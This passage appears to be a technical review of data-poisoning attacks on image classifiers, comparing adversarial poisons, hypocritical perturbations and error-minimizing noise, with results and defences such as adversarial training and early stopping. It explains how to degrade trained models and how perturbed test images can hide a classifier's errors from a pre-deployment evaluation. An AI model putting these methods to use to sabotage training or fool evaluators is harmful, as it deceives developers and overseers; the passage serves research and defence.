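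Their other experiment directly challenges the idea that sinks are harmless. They pushed nine classes towards the first class, left the first class clean, and trained a network on the result. In the illustration, the first class's pattern would then appear under all ten labels and be useless for telling them apart. But the network assigned every test image to the first class, which gives 10% accuracy on a balanced test set. This is probably again because the first class was the only one without perturbations. The concentration account may therefore hold only when the poisoner perturbs the whole training set, as in the ImageNet experiments. Otherwise, the clean images give the network another way to make errors.

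Chen and colleagues also protected ten widely different classes in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On those ten, a ResNet-18 victim had an accuracy of 2.30% with the poison from Fowl's group and 0.00% with the poison from Chen's group.

Wang and colleagues tested faces by perturbing all the training photographs of the ten people with the most pictures in Webface, 5,338 images. An ordinary victim model's accuracy fell from 89.18% to 27.46%. That is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though the perturbation budget was four times larger than in the test by Fowl's group. The two results are hard to compare because the attacks, victims and number of people all differed.

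### The misattributed 6.25%

In the CIFAR-10 results of Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 6.25% after untargeted poisoning and 7.25% after class-targeted poisoning. The 6.25% is the best-known figure, and it is easily mistaken for the class-targeted result. Their comparison with rival methods labels it only "adversarial poisoning", and they recommend the class-targeted poison as the better option and use it to test defences.

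In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, including Fowl, described the main poison from Fowl's group as a targeted 250-step attack that lowers a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 6.25%. The correct figure is 7.25% (±0.44 points). Fowl's group had released only the untargeted images, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made the targeted version themselves with the published code, as they mention in a footnote. Their victim model finished at 8.15%, which they call slightly less effective than the original. Measured against the correct figure, the shortfall is about one point instead of two.

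Chen and colleagues also describe the method as a targeted attack, but one row of their results combines 6.25% for ResNet-18, from the untargeted poison, with 6.22% for DenseNet-121, from the class-targeted one. On these two networks, the untargeted poison gives 6.25% and 7.16%, and the class-targeted poison gives 7.25% and 6.22%.

One percentage point hardly matters for the strength of the attack, but the mistake hides the instability because it attributes a result from one of the better runs of a much less repeatable attack to a repeatable one. Later papers often call the method "targeted adversarial poisoning" (TAP), and those that reran it got a wide range of results.

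In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with flips and crops on CIFAR-10 poisoned with TAP at 8/255 and measured 19.11% accuracy. The self-ensemble poison gave 8.94% in the same test, so it was again the stronger of the two. Without flips and crops, the victims reached 35.90% and 28.43%, so this augmentation made both poisons stronger. Liu and colleagues used less weight decay than Chen's group and a different learning-rate schedule, and their network reached only 91.45% on clean data. These differences may explain part of the gap between 19.11% and 7.25%. Making the TAP images took them about 11 hours, and making the self-ensemble images took about seven and a half.

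Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, reran TAP with a budget of 25/255, three times the usual size, and averaged the results over ten runs. Models trained on the poisoned data reached 8.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 7.8% on CIFAR-100. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 62.1% to 21.8%, whereas Fowl's group had reached 1.45% on all 1,000 classes with much smaller changes. The subset contained only a fifth of the images of those classes, and a surrogate trained on so few images may have weaker features to pass on. In this test, a fixed target class was not enough to make the poison as strong as the original ImageNet result would suggest.

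## Hypocritical perturbations, which lower a pretrained model's error

The poisons described so far push each picture towards a wrong class. If the target is the correct class instead, the same procedure pushes a picture of a dog further towards "dog", and the surrogate classifies it correctly with even more confidence. Over three papers, Lue Tao, Lei Feng and their collaborators found that training on such pictures can still harm a victim. A victim that trains in the ordinary way becomes less accurate on clean images. A victim that uses adversarial training stays accurate, and even improves, but loses much of its resistance to attack.

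### Hiding a model's mistakes

Hypocritical perturbations began as a way to cheat on an evaluation. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) considered a developer who tests a classifier on fresh images before deploying it. Anyone who can alter those images can hide the classifier's errors. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car must pass a test on a fixed route to get a permit, and someone disguised as a road cleaner alters a stop sign on that route.

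Take an image $x$ of class $y$ that a classifier $f$ gets wrong. A hypocritical example is an altered image $x'$ with

$$f(x')=y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon.$$

This is an adversarial example in reverse. The researchers found hypocritical examples by running PGD to lower the loss on the correct label.

The attack can make very bad classifiers look accurate. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, about 90% of which were wrong, scored 9.8% on clean test images and 100% on the same images after perturbations of up to 8/255. A small untrained fully connected network went from 8.56% to 99.56%. An untrained VGG-16 reached only 57.25%, so the attack is less reliable on untrained networks.

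Hypocritical perturbations also matter for poisoning, because a victim can normally detect an availability poison by testing the trained model. A ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data had 11.13% accuracy on clean test images but 100% on hypocritically perturbed ones. A poisoner who also controlled the test images could hide the damage until the model was in use.

Adversarial training only partly prevents this. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 84.08% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 96.92% on hypocritical ones, so the perturbations hid about four fifths of its errors. They also moved misclassified images to the correct class much more often than similar perturbations moved them to a chosen wrong class, especially on datasets with 100 or 200 classes. This is presumably because a misclassified picture of a dog still contains many dog features, which a perturbation only has to strengthen.

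### The same perturbation in the training set

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, the 2021 paper that also tested a class-targeted poison, Tao and colleagues added hypocritical perturbations to training images. The objective is easiest to understand next to two others:

$$\text{class-targeted:}\quad \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i))$$

$$\text{hypocritical:}\quad \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i)$$

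$$\text{error-minimizing:}\quad \min_{\theta}\,\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The class-targeted and hypocritical attacks both lower the loss of a fixed surrogate $\theta^*$ and differ only in the label they use. The untargeted attack uses the same label as the hypocritical one but raises the loss.

Error-minimizing noise differs in that $\theta$ changes along with the noise. Tao and colleagues describe their attack as a special case of error-minimizing noise, which is fair as a description of the formula, but the two methods probably produce different patterns. The fixed surrogate was trained on clean photographs, so a hypocritical perturbation strengthens patterns that actually predict the class. A network trained on the noise from the start can come to rely on any pattern that makes its loss small, including patterns absent from clean photographs.

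Training the fixed surrogate and perturbing all of CIFAR-10 took 38.5 minutes, compared with more than five days for DeepConfuse.

### Why stronger features can make a classifier worse

A victim trained on exaggerated dog features will meet ordinary dogs at test time. Tao and colleagues analyse the consequences in a model with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, in which an image consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

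$$x_1\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. The strong feature represents a robust feature, and the weak features are non-robust because a small shift can reverse their sign.

The best classifier for such data multiplies each feature by its mean and adds up the results, so it answers with the sign of $x_1+\eta\sum_{i\ge2}x_i$. Now suppose that the poisoner shifts every weak feature by $\epsilon$ towards the correct class. In the training data, each weak feature has the mean $\eta+\epsilon$, and the victim gives it that much weight. On clean images its accuracy is

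$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+d\,\eta(\eta+\epsilon)}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d(\eta+\epsilon)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The numerator is the average signal and the denominator is the noise.

Let $\sigma=0.5$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=400$. A classifier trained on clean data is right 97.9% of the time. If the poisoner shifts the weak features by 0.3, their mean in training is 0.31, which is 31 times their mean in clean images. The victim fits the training data almost perfectly. On clean images the signal is $1+400\times0.01\times0.31=2.24$ and the noise is $0.5\sqrt{1+400\times0.31^2}\approx3.14$, so accuracy falls to about 76%. The victim gave the 400 noisy features a large weight because they were informative in training, but at test time they are just as noisy and have lost nearly all their signal.

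The theorem in the paper covers a milder case, $\epsilon=2\eta$, where the weak features become three times as strong. It shows that hypocritical perturbations then always increase the error on clean data, and that perturbations towards the wrong class increase it more. The theorem does not give the size of either increase, but according to the formulas, the hypocritical shift never lowers accuracy by more than about 3.5 percentage points, whatever the noise level or the number of features. With many weak features it has almost no effect, because even a badly weighted sum of them identifies the class. Perturbations towards the wrong class become more harmful as the number of weak features grows. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $d\eta^2=3$, the victim of those perturbations is right only 2.3% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the victim of hypocritical ones.

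An exaggeration can therefore ruin a classifier only if it is large compared with the natural strength of the features. The best classifier in the model always uses the strong feature, but a real network may neglect it and do worse for that reason too. Tao and colleagues point to earlier findings that neural networks often learn only some of the predictive features.

### Five poisons under ordinary and adversarial training

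The 2021 paper compares five ways of perturbing a training set, P1 to P5. The table shows the clean accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Poison | Perturbation of an image of class $y$ | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.62 | 85.18 |
| P1, class-targeted | Its own, towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70 | 84.18 |
| P2, hypocritical | Its own, towards $y$ | 61.35 | 86.74 |
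| P3, universal class-targeted | Shared by the whole class, towards a fixed wrong class | 9.40 | 86.37 |
| P4, universal hypocritical | Shared by the whole class, towards $y$ | 13.58 | 83.18 |
| P5, random | A random pattern shared by the whole class | 10.12 | 84.57 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of about one point mean little. Under ordinary training, the hypocritical poison P2 is by far the weakest of the five. This matches the theorem's ordering, but the 33-point loss is far larger than the model allows for $\epsilon=2\eta$.

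Hypocritical perturbations do much more damage when all the images of a class share one. Accuracy then falls from 61.35% to 13.58%. The researchers suggest that a network easily picks up a feature that recurs in every image of a class. Even a random pattern unrelated to the class's appearance (P5) works, although it failed against a DenseNet-121 in another experiment, which used an $\ell_2$ budget.

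Adversarial training restored accuracy to between 83% and 87% in every case. The reason does not depend on the type of poison. The defender looks for the worst image within $\epsilon$ of each training image and trains on it. The clean original also lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned image, so the worst loss is at least as high as the loss on the original. Writing $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ for the poisoned data, $\mathcal{R}_{nat}$ for the average loss on unaltered inputs and $\mathcal{R}_{adv}$ for the average worst loss, Tao and colleagues prove that

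$$\mathcal{R}_{nat}(f,\mathcal{D})\le\mathcal{R}_{adv}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

A defender who makes the right-hand side small also makes the loss on clean images small.

Training on the hypocritical poison gave the highest accuracy in the last column, 86.74%, compared with 85.18% for training on clean images. The poison also raised accuracy with the two other versions of adversarial training in the paper, so the gain was probably not chance, although accuracy is not the only thing that matters to the defender.

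### Attacking robustness

Developers use adversarial training to get a network that withstands perturbed test images, and accuracy on clean images does not measure that. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, asked whether a poison could take the robustness away. They call this a stability attack. Its objective has the same two levels as the availability poisoner's problem, but the loss now applies to attacked test images:

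$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\xi;\theta(\delta)),y)\Big].$$

The victim's parameters $\theta(\delta)$ come from training on the perturbed images, usually with adversarial training, because an ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness to lose.

The 2022 paper uses the same model of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. It compares the natural classifier, $\mathrm{sign}(x_1+\eta\sum_{i\ge2}x_i)$, which is the best one for clean data, with the robust classifier, $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$, which ignores the weak features.

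Let $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma=1/3$ and $d=30{,}000$, and allow test-time perturbations of 0.02 per feature. On clean data, the natural classifier is almost never wrong and the robust one is right 99.9% of the time. The attack shifts the mean of each weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01, which reduces the natural classifier's accuracy to below 1%, while the robust classifier's accuracy remains about 99.8%.

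### Why one poison is harmless and the other is not

The poisoner uses the natural classifier as the surrogate. Its weights are all positive, so the perturbation that lowers its loss most adds $\epsilon y$ to every feature. This hypocritical poison moves every mean by $\epsilon$ towards the correct class, to $(1+\epsilon)y$ for the strong feature and $(\eta+\epsilon)y$ for the weak ones. An adversarial poison subtracts $\epsilon y$ instead, so the means become $(1-\epsilon)y$ and $(\eta-\epsilon)y$.

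The victim then applies adversarial training with its own budget, $\epsilon_d$. For a linear classifier it is possible to work out what this does to each feature:

1. If a feature has a positive weight, the most damaging perturbation moves it by $\epsilon_d$ towards the wrong class. A mean of $m y$ becomes $(m-\epsilon_d)y$.
2. If $m-\epsilon_d$ is above zero, the feature still helps, and the best classifier gives it a weight in proportion to what is left.
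3. If $m-\epsilon_d$ is zero or negative, a positive weight only adds noise or causes errors. A negative weight does not help either, because the damaging perturbation then goes the other way and makes the mean $(m+\epsilon_d)y$, which is positive in all the cases here. The best weight is zero.

The table shows the result of these steps for each kind of training data. Each cell gives the mean for $y=+1$ before and then after the defence perturbs the data.

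| Training data | Defence budget | Strong feature | Weak features | Resulting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $\epsilon$ | $1\to1-\epsilon$ | $\eta\to\eta-\epsilon$, not positive | Robust |
| Adversarial poison | $\epsilon$ | $1-\epsilon\to1-2\epsilon$ | $\eta-\epsilon\to\eta-2\epsilon$, not positive | Robust |
| Hypocritical poison | $\epsilon$ | $1+\epsilon\to1$ | $\eta+\epsilon\to\eta$ | Natural |
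| Hypocritical poison | $\epsilon+\eta$ | $1+\epsilon\to1-\eta$ | $\eta+\epsilon\to0$ | Robust |

The row for clean data assumes that $\epsilon$ is at least $\eta$. The result for the adversarial poison, which is the paper's harmless case, holds when $\epsilon$ is at least $\eta/2$ and below $1/2$. Ordinary training on this data would give the weak features negative weights whenever $\epsilon$ exceeds $\eta$. Adversarial training prevents this because perturbing a negatively weighted feature restores its original mean, so the negative weight increases the training loss. The victim therefore drops the weak features and learns the robust classifier.

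In the harmful case, the defence's perturbations subtract exactly what the poisoner added, leaving the victim with the clean means, 1 and $\eta$. Adversarial training on the hypocritical poison therefore gives the same classifier as ordinary training on clean images. This classifier is the best one for clean data but is unprotected against attack. In the numerical example, it is right almost every time on clean images and less than 1% of the time under attack.

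The last row shows that the defence works again once its budget reaches $\epsilon+\eta$. With any smaller budget, a little of every weak feature remains, and the victim uses all of them.

Tao and colleagues prove that, for data in general, a defender's budget of $2\epsilon$ is enough. If the poisoner moves an image by at most $\epsilon$ and a test-time attacker moves the clean original by at most $\epsilon$, the two resulting images are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. A defender who searches within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned image therefore covers every image the attacker could make from the clean one, so the defender's loss is an upper bound on the loss the attacker can cause.

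### What the theorems leave out

The results for the harmless and harmful cases are theorems about linear classifiers. Tao and colleagues consider only linear classifiers because adversarial training of non-linear ones is very hard to analyse, even for this simple data. A deep network does not have one fixed weight per feature, and a perturbation can change how it combines features.

The proofs also assume that the victim minimises its error over the whole population of images. A real victim minimises a surrogate loss on a finite training set, and adversarially trained networks do much worse on new images than on their training images. The model's features are independent, equally noisy, and available to the attacker one at a time. Pixels and the features that networks compute from them have none of these properties.

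With only two classes, there is one wrong direction, so untargeted and class-targeted poisons are indistinguishable in the model. All images in a class also get the same perturbation, so in this respect the theorem describes the shared patterns of P4 better than the individual perturbations in the researchers' experiments.

The proof that $2\epsilon$ is enough needs none of these assumptions and also covers deep networks. However, its guarantee is weak if training with the larger budget fails to reach a low loss, which is a common difficulty, because the upper limit is then high.

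### A slightly robust surrogate

In the model, the natural classifier is not completely fragile, because a perturbation smaller than $\eta$ leaves every weak feature positively correlated with the correct label. Tao and colleagues therefore tried slightly robust surrogates. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs with a budget of 2/255, compared with the poisoner's 8/255, and then perturbed each image with 100 steps of PGD to lower the surrogate's loss on the correct label. Among the surrogate budgets they tested, 2/255 gave the most harmful poison.

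Fowl's group found that adversarial poisons are ineffective when crafted with an adversarially trained surrogate. Tao and colleagues attribute that failure mainly to the direction of the perturbations. Some robustness in the surrogate helps here, probably because a non-robust feature that survives a perturbation of 2/255 is also harder for the victim's adversarial training to remove. The experiments do not isolate this effect.

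The victim models were ResNet-18s adversarially trained at 8/255, the usual perturbation budget. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks and is the more reliable of the two tests.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under 20 steps of PGD | Under AutoAttack |
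|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 50.63 | 46.99 |
| DeepConfuse | 81.25 | 48.25 | 44.79 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 83.67 | 50.74 | 47.25 |
| Adversarial poison of Fowl's group | 77.35 | 49.95 | 46.13 |
| Hypocritical, slightly robust surrogate | 88.07 | 37.61 | 35.44 |

These results agree with the theorems. The adversarial poison lowered robustness by less than a point, while the hypocritical poison lowered it by between 11 and 13 points. The hypocritical poison also raised clean accuracy by about six points, as expected if the victim uses more of the features that predict the class but are easily disrupted. Because of this gain, a developer who compared the models on ordinary test images would choose the poisoned one.

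The difference between adversarial and hypocritical perturbations was smaller on other datasets. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, adversarial perturbations made with the same slightly robust surrogate cut accuracy under PGD from 57.15% to 46.71%, and hypocritical ones cut it to 38.17%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under PGD was 22.99% with clean training images, 20.01% with adversarial perturbations and 15.61% with hypocritical ones. Adversarial perturbations were therefore not harmless outside the model, although hypocritical ones did more damage on every dataset. The hypocritical perturbations also transferred from the ResNet-18 surrogate to five other architectures, including a much wider network, whose accuracy under PGD fell from 53.91% to 41.07%.

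To check the mechanism, the researchers repeated the random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, attacking first the poisoned victim and then a victim trained on clean images. A new network trained on the first dataset scored 56.77% on ordinary images, and one trained on the second scored 27.46%. The poisoned victim had evidently learned many more features that small perturbations can manipulate. Leakage of robust features is unlikely to explain a 29-point difference when both victims were attacked in the same way, although Goh's objection about it does apply to this kind of dataset.

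The researchers also compared their method with robust error-minimizing noise, which another group designed to defeat adversarial training. That method trains a network and its noise together, with an extra layer of optimisation for the defender's perturbations, and it reduced the victim's accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.09%. The hypocritical attack, which uses a fixed surrogate, reduced it to 32.79% once the researchers added random image transformations to the crafting step, as the other method does. The hypocritical attack took 36 minutes, compared with about 22 hours for the joint optimisation.

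The hypocritical poison made with the fixed surrogate does less damage to ordinary training than several other poisons. A ResNet-18 trained on it without any defence kept 75.92% accuracy on clean images, compared with 22.72% for Huang's error-minimizing noise and 8.60% for the adversarial poison of Fowl's group. The fixed-surrogate poison also did less damage than the hypocritical poison in the 2021 paper, which came from an ordinarily trained surrogate and left accuracy at 61.35%. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one would expect this result if a slightly robust surrogate adds features that hold up better in clean images.

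### The larger defence budget

According to the theory, a defender facing an 8/255 poison needs a budget between 8/255 and 16/255. Tao and colleagues searched this range and got the best results at 14/255 with standard adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.44% to 48.63%, slightly above the 46.99% that the usual budget gives on clean images. Two other versions of adversarial training did best at 12/255 and 14/255 and reached about the same accuracy.

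Clean accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00% at the larger budget, as expected under the model when the victim gives up the weak features. A defender must also find the right budget by trial, without knowing how much the poisoner changed the images, or whether anyone did, and each trial is a full run of adversarial training. Measures that need less compute helped less. Blurring the training images raised accuracy under AutoAttack only to 40.07%, and random noise and other augmentations did worse.

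Like the availability poisons, the attack depends on poisoning nearly all of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy under PGD was 37.61% when every training image was poisoned, 41.51% when 10% were clean, 49.20% when 60% were clean, and 50.63% when all were clean. A defender who had some clean images would still have gained from keeping the poisoned ones, because training on the clean images alone gave 30.65% in the 10% case and 47.17% in the 60% case.

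## Error-maximizing against error-minimizing poisons

Under ordinary training, the error-minimizing noise of Huang and colleagues does much more damage than hypocritical perturbations. It is therefore the more important of the two to compare with adversarial poisons, which raise the loss. Researchers disagree on whether it ranks above or below adversarial poisons.

### The alternating optimisation

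The poisoner starts with an untrained network and gives every image a small perturbation. Two steps then alternate:

1. Train the network briefly on the perturbed images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the network fixed and run PGD on the perturbations, moving each pixel value in the direction that lowers the loss on the correct label, within the budget of 8/255.

Network training and PGD steps alternate until the network makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. In each round, the network learns any regularity already in the perturbations, and the PGD steps then strengthen it.

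The noise can be sample-wise, with a separate perturbation for each image ($x_i'=x_i+\delta_i$), or class-wise, with one perturbation shared by all images of a class ($x_i'=x_i+\delta_{y_i}$). For CIFAR-10, class-wise noise requires only ten patterns instead of 50,000. A class-wise pattern identifies the label by construction, whereas sample-wise noise does so only if the optimisation gives the perturbations of a class something in common. In the original experiments, a ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs finished with 19.9% accuracy on sample-wise noise and 16.4% on class-wise noise.

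### Twenty steps or 250

Huang and colleagues also tested error-maximizing noise, which they made with 20 steps of PGD. According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, clean accuracy was lower with the sample-wise error-minimizing noise than with any of the alternatives, from the start of training to the end. Fowl and colleagues reversed the order a few months later. With 250 steps and the same budget, their adversarial poison left a ResNet-18 with 6.25% accuracy, and error-minimizing noise left it with 19.85%. (Their earlier workshop paper gave 19.93% for the noise.)

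The usual explanation, the number of steps, is broadly right. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that 20-step adversarial examples fail to mislead networks during training and that 250 steps make them work. But fewer than 250 steps can be enough. The poison that Fowl's group made with 50 steps left the ResNet-18 at 16.53% accuracy, already below the 19.85% for error-minimizing noise.

Below 50 steps, the results vary with the details of the attack. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made two ten-step poisons, one with PGD, which reduced a victim's accuracy to 61.84%, and one with MI-FGSM, which reduced it to 25.27%. MI-FGSM resembles PGD but follows a running average of past gradients. The two poisons also came from different surrogates, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18. The outcome of a 20-step attack therefore depends on more than the step count. The poison that Fowl's group reported was also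 one of their better ones. It is unclear how strong the error-maximizing noise of Huang and colleagues would have been with more steps and nothing else changed.

### Final and peak accuracy

Both groups judged a poison mainly by the network's accuracy after training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued that a low final accuracy does not protect the data if the victim could have stopped training earlier and kept a more accurate network. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 50. For each run they recorded the final accuracy on clean test images and the peak accuracy, which is the highest test accuracy at any epoch.

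The table gives the results for three PGD poisons, all class-targeted, and the two forms of error-minimizing noise. Lower figures mean a stronger poison.

| Poison | Surrogate | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy | Fall from peak to end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | ResNet-50 | 61.84% | 83.43% | 21.59 |
| PGD, 100 steps | ResNet-50 | 11.59% | 45.02% | 33.43 |
| PGD, 250 steps | ResNet-18 | 8.15% | 57.30% | 49.15 |
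| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | ResNet-18 | 32.83% | 33.77% | 0.94 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | ResNet-18 | 19.19% | 33.22% | 14.03 |

The 250-step poison is the strongest of the five by final accuracy, the 100-step poison is second, and the sample-wise noise is next to last. But both forms of error-minimizing noise are stronger than every PGD poison by peak accuracy. The victim of the 250-step poison peaked at epoch 8 and then lost most of its accuracy, while the peak accuracy of the sample-wise noise's victim was not much higher than its final accuracy.

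It would be a mistake to read the PGD rows as a clean test of the step count. The 100-step poison has a lower peak than the 250-step one, but it also came from a different surrogate, and either difference could explain the result. The MI-FGSM poisons are better for this purpose, since all three came from a ResNet-18:

| Steps of MI-FGSM | Final accuracy | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.27% | 71.18% |
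| 100 | 14.58% | 69.05% |
| 250 | 12.36% | 70.20% |

More steps halved the final accuracy but left the peak almost unchanged, so at least for this attack, extra steps don't prevent the victim from having a decent network earlier in training.

The same experiments also show that an attack that often fools trained networks is not necessarily a strong poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested each poisoned training set on four networks trained on clean data and counted the misclassified images. On average, the 250-step PGD poison fooled the networks 91.70% of the time, the 100-step PGD poison 80.26% and the 100-step MI-FGSM poison only 41.46%. Yet the two 100-step poisons left victims with similar final accuracies, 11.59% for PGD and 14.58% for MI-FGSM. Some attacks that alter colours and shapes fooled the four networks about as often as the 250-step poison but barely harmed victims.

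Peak accuracy is the highest of 100 readings, and a single lucky epoch can raise it because a poisoned network's accuracy can jump from epoch to epoch while the learning rate is high. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also give only one figure per poison, without error margins. A gap of half a point, such as that between the two forms of error-minimizing noise, is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap of more than 20 points between the noise and the 250-step poison is too large to be chance variation of this kind.

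### Why the order reverses

The reversal seems to come from differences in how quickly a victim model can learn each poison's perturbations and in whether clean photographs contain the same patterns.

The first difference concerns the training loss. If a network gives the correct label the probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and its derivative with respect to the network's raw score $z$ for that label is

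$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z}=p-1.$$

The size of this number, $1-p$, sets how hard the image pushes the network to change. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has $p=0.1$, so the push is 0.9. Once the network gives the label a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01, which is 90 times weaker. This is true whatever the network bases its prediction on. If it relies on a pattern in the perturbations that reveals the label, it has hardly any further pressure to learn what a dog looks like. The earlier this happens, the less of the visible content the network has learned.

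Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how quickly networks learned each poison by recording the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5, the loss of a network that gives every correct label a probability of about 0.61. They say the threshold was arbitrary, though nearly 85% of their poisons reached it by epoch 10. The poisons that networks learned faster had lower peak accuracy. The lowest peak, 24.51%, came from a class-wise pattern of four flat patches of random colour, which was not optimised against any network.

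This suggests why error-minimizing noise has the lower peak. Its optimisation starts from an untrained network, so a network must be able to learn its patterns early in training. The adversarial poisoner attacks a finished network, and a new network may need several epochs to find the features that a finished network uses. During those epochs, the visible content is easier to use for predicting the label, and the victim learns enough of it to classify more than half of the clean test images. The result fits the argument by Chen and colleagues that a poisoner should attack checkpoints from throughout training, though their experiments did not report peak accuracy in a way that would test this explanation.

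The second difference, rather than speed, probably explains why the adversarial victim ends up so much worse. Error-minimizing noise need not resemble anything in a natural photograph. A clean photograph of a dog lacks this noise, so the network falls back on what little it has learned about dogs, which is why it still scores 20% or 30%. The adversarial victim has tied real features to the wrong labels, so clean images mislead it more as it comes to rely on those features during training.

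The evidence for the link with speed is a correlation across 25 poisons of several types. These types differ in more than speed, so part of the pattern may come from the contrast between class-wise and sample-wise perturbations. A stronger test would vary how fast a network learns one fixed poison. Even so, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, including Fowl, cautioned against using error-maximizing noise to protect data because of the high peaks.

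### What a victim needs in order to stop early

Early stopping means saving the network at regular intervals during training and keeping the copy that does best on a hold-out set of labelled images that the network does not train on. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call it a passive defence because developers commonly use it even when they do not suspect an attack.

But early stopping needs clean hold-out images, and many developers set aside part of the data they collected. If the poisoner perturbed all of that data, the hold-out images contain the same kinds of pattern as the training images, and a network that has learned those patterns will do well on them. The developer would then see accuracy rise throughout training and would probably pick one of the last and worst copies of the network. The peak accuracies in the table also come from the clean test set itself, so they are the best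 that early stopping could achieve, not what a developer should expect.

A developer needs only a few clean images to notice the problem. With 100 of them, the measured accuracy of a network whose true accuracy is 57% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a network at 8%. Choosing the best among neighbouring epochs takes more images, but a slightly wrong choice lowers accuracy only a little.

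However, a developer with many clean images doesn't need the poisoned ones, since 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images alone gave Fowl and colleagues 82.30% accuracy. Early stopping therefore helps a victim who has enough clean images to test a network but too few to train one. Peak accuracy is the right measure for a data owner who wants to be sure that no useful network can be trained on the data, but even by that measure the adversarial poison does a lot of damage, since the peak of 57% is far below the roughly 94% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches on the same task.

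### Reruns up to 2026

Several groups have since run both kinds of poison in the same experiment, usually as baselines for a new method. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained their victim models for 200 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.5 and declined smoothly. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.1. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Except where noted, the victims were trained with random flips and crops.

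| Experiment | Adversarial poison | Accuracy after adversarial poison | Accuracy after error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues (2021) | Untargeted, 250 steps | 6.25% | 19.85% |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2022), final accuracy | Class-targeted, 250 steps | 8.15% | 32.83% |
| Tao and colleagues (2022) | Poison of Fowl's group | 8.60% | 22.72% |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Labelled only "AP" | 11.21% | 24.17% |
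| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Class-targeted | 19.11% | 24.82% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026), no flips or crops | Class-targeted | 35.90% | 21.43% |

When the victim flipped and cropped its images, the adversarial poison always led to lower accuracy than the error-minimizing one, by margins from under 6 points to almost 25. Accuracy under the adversarial poison varies about threefold between the first and fifth rows. No single setting accounts for this difference, since the poison variants, learning rates, weight decay and number of epochs all differ. Zhu and colleagues describe their baseline only as "strong adversarial poisons", which would fit either variant. Their victim models also reached 94.45% accuracy on clean data, three points more than those of Liu and colleagues.

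In the last row, dropping flips and crops weakened the adversarial poison but hardly affected error-minimizing noise, which became the stronger poison by more than 14 points. The weakening is surprising, since augmentation should disturb a delicate perturbation. A network that sees each picture in the same position every time may memorise it by its visible content and so depend less on the features the attack added, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Most developers augment their images, so the fifth row is more relevant in practice.

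The researchers also disagree about what counts as a good result. Zhu and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better throughout. Liu and colleagues consider a result better the closer it is to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, and remark that the field has no common criterion. By their measure, a poison that leaves 6.25% accuracy is not better than one that leaves 10%. This view has some merit, because a victim with a few clean images could correct a classifier that is reliably wrong. Chance accuracy is ideal if the data owner wants nobody to extract anything from the pictures, but lower accuracy is at least as good if the aim is to leave a careless scraper with a useless product.

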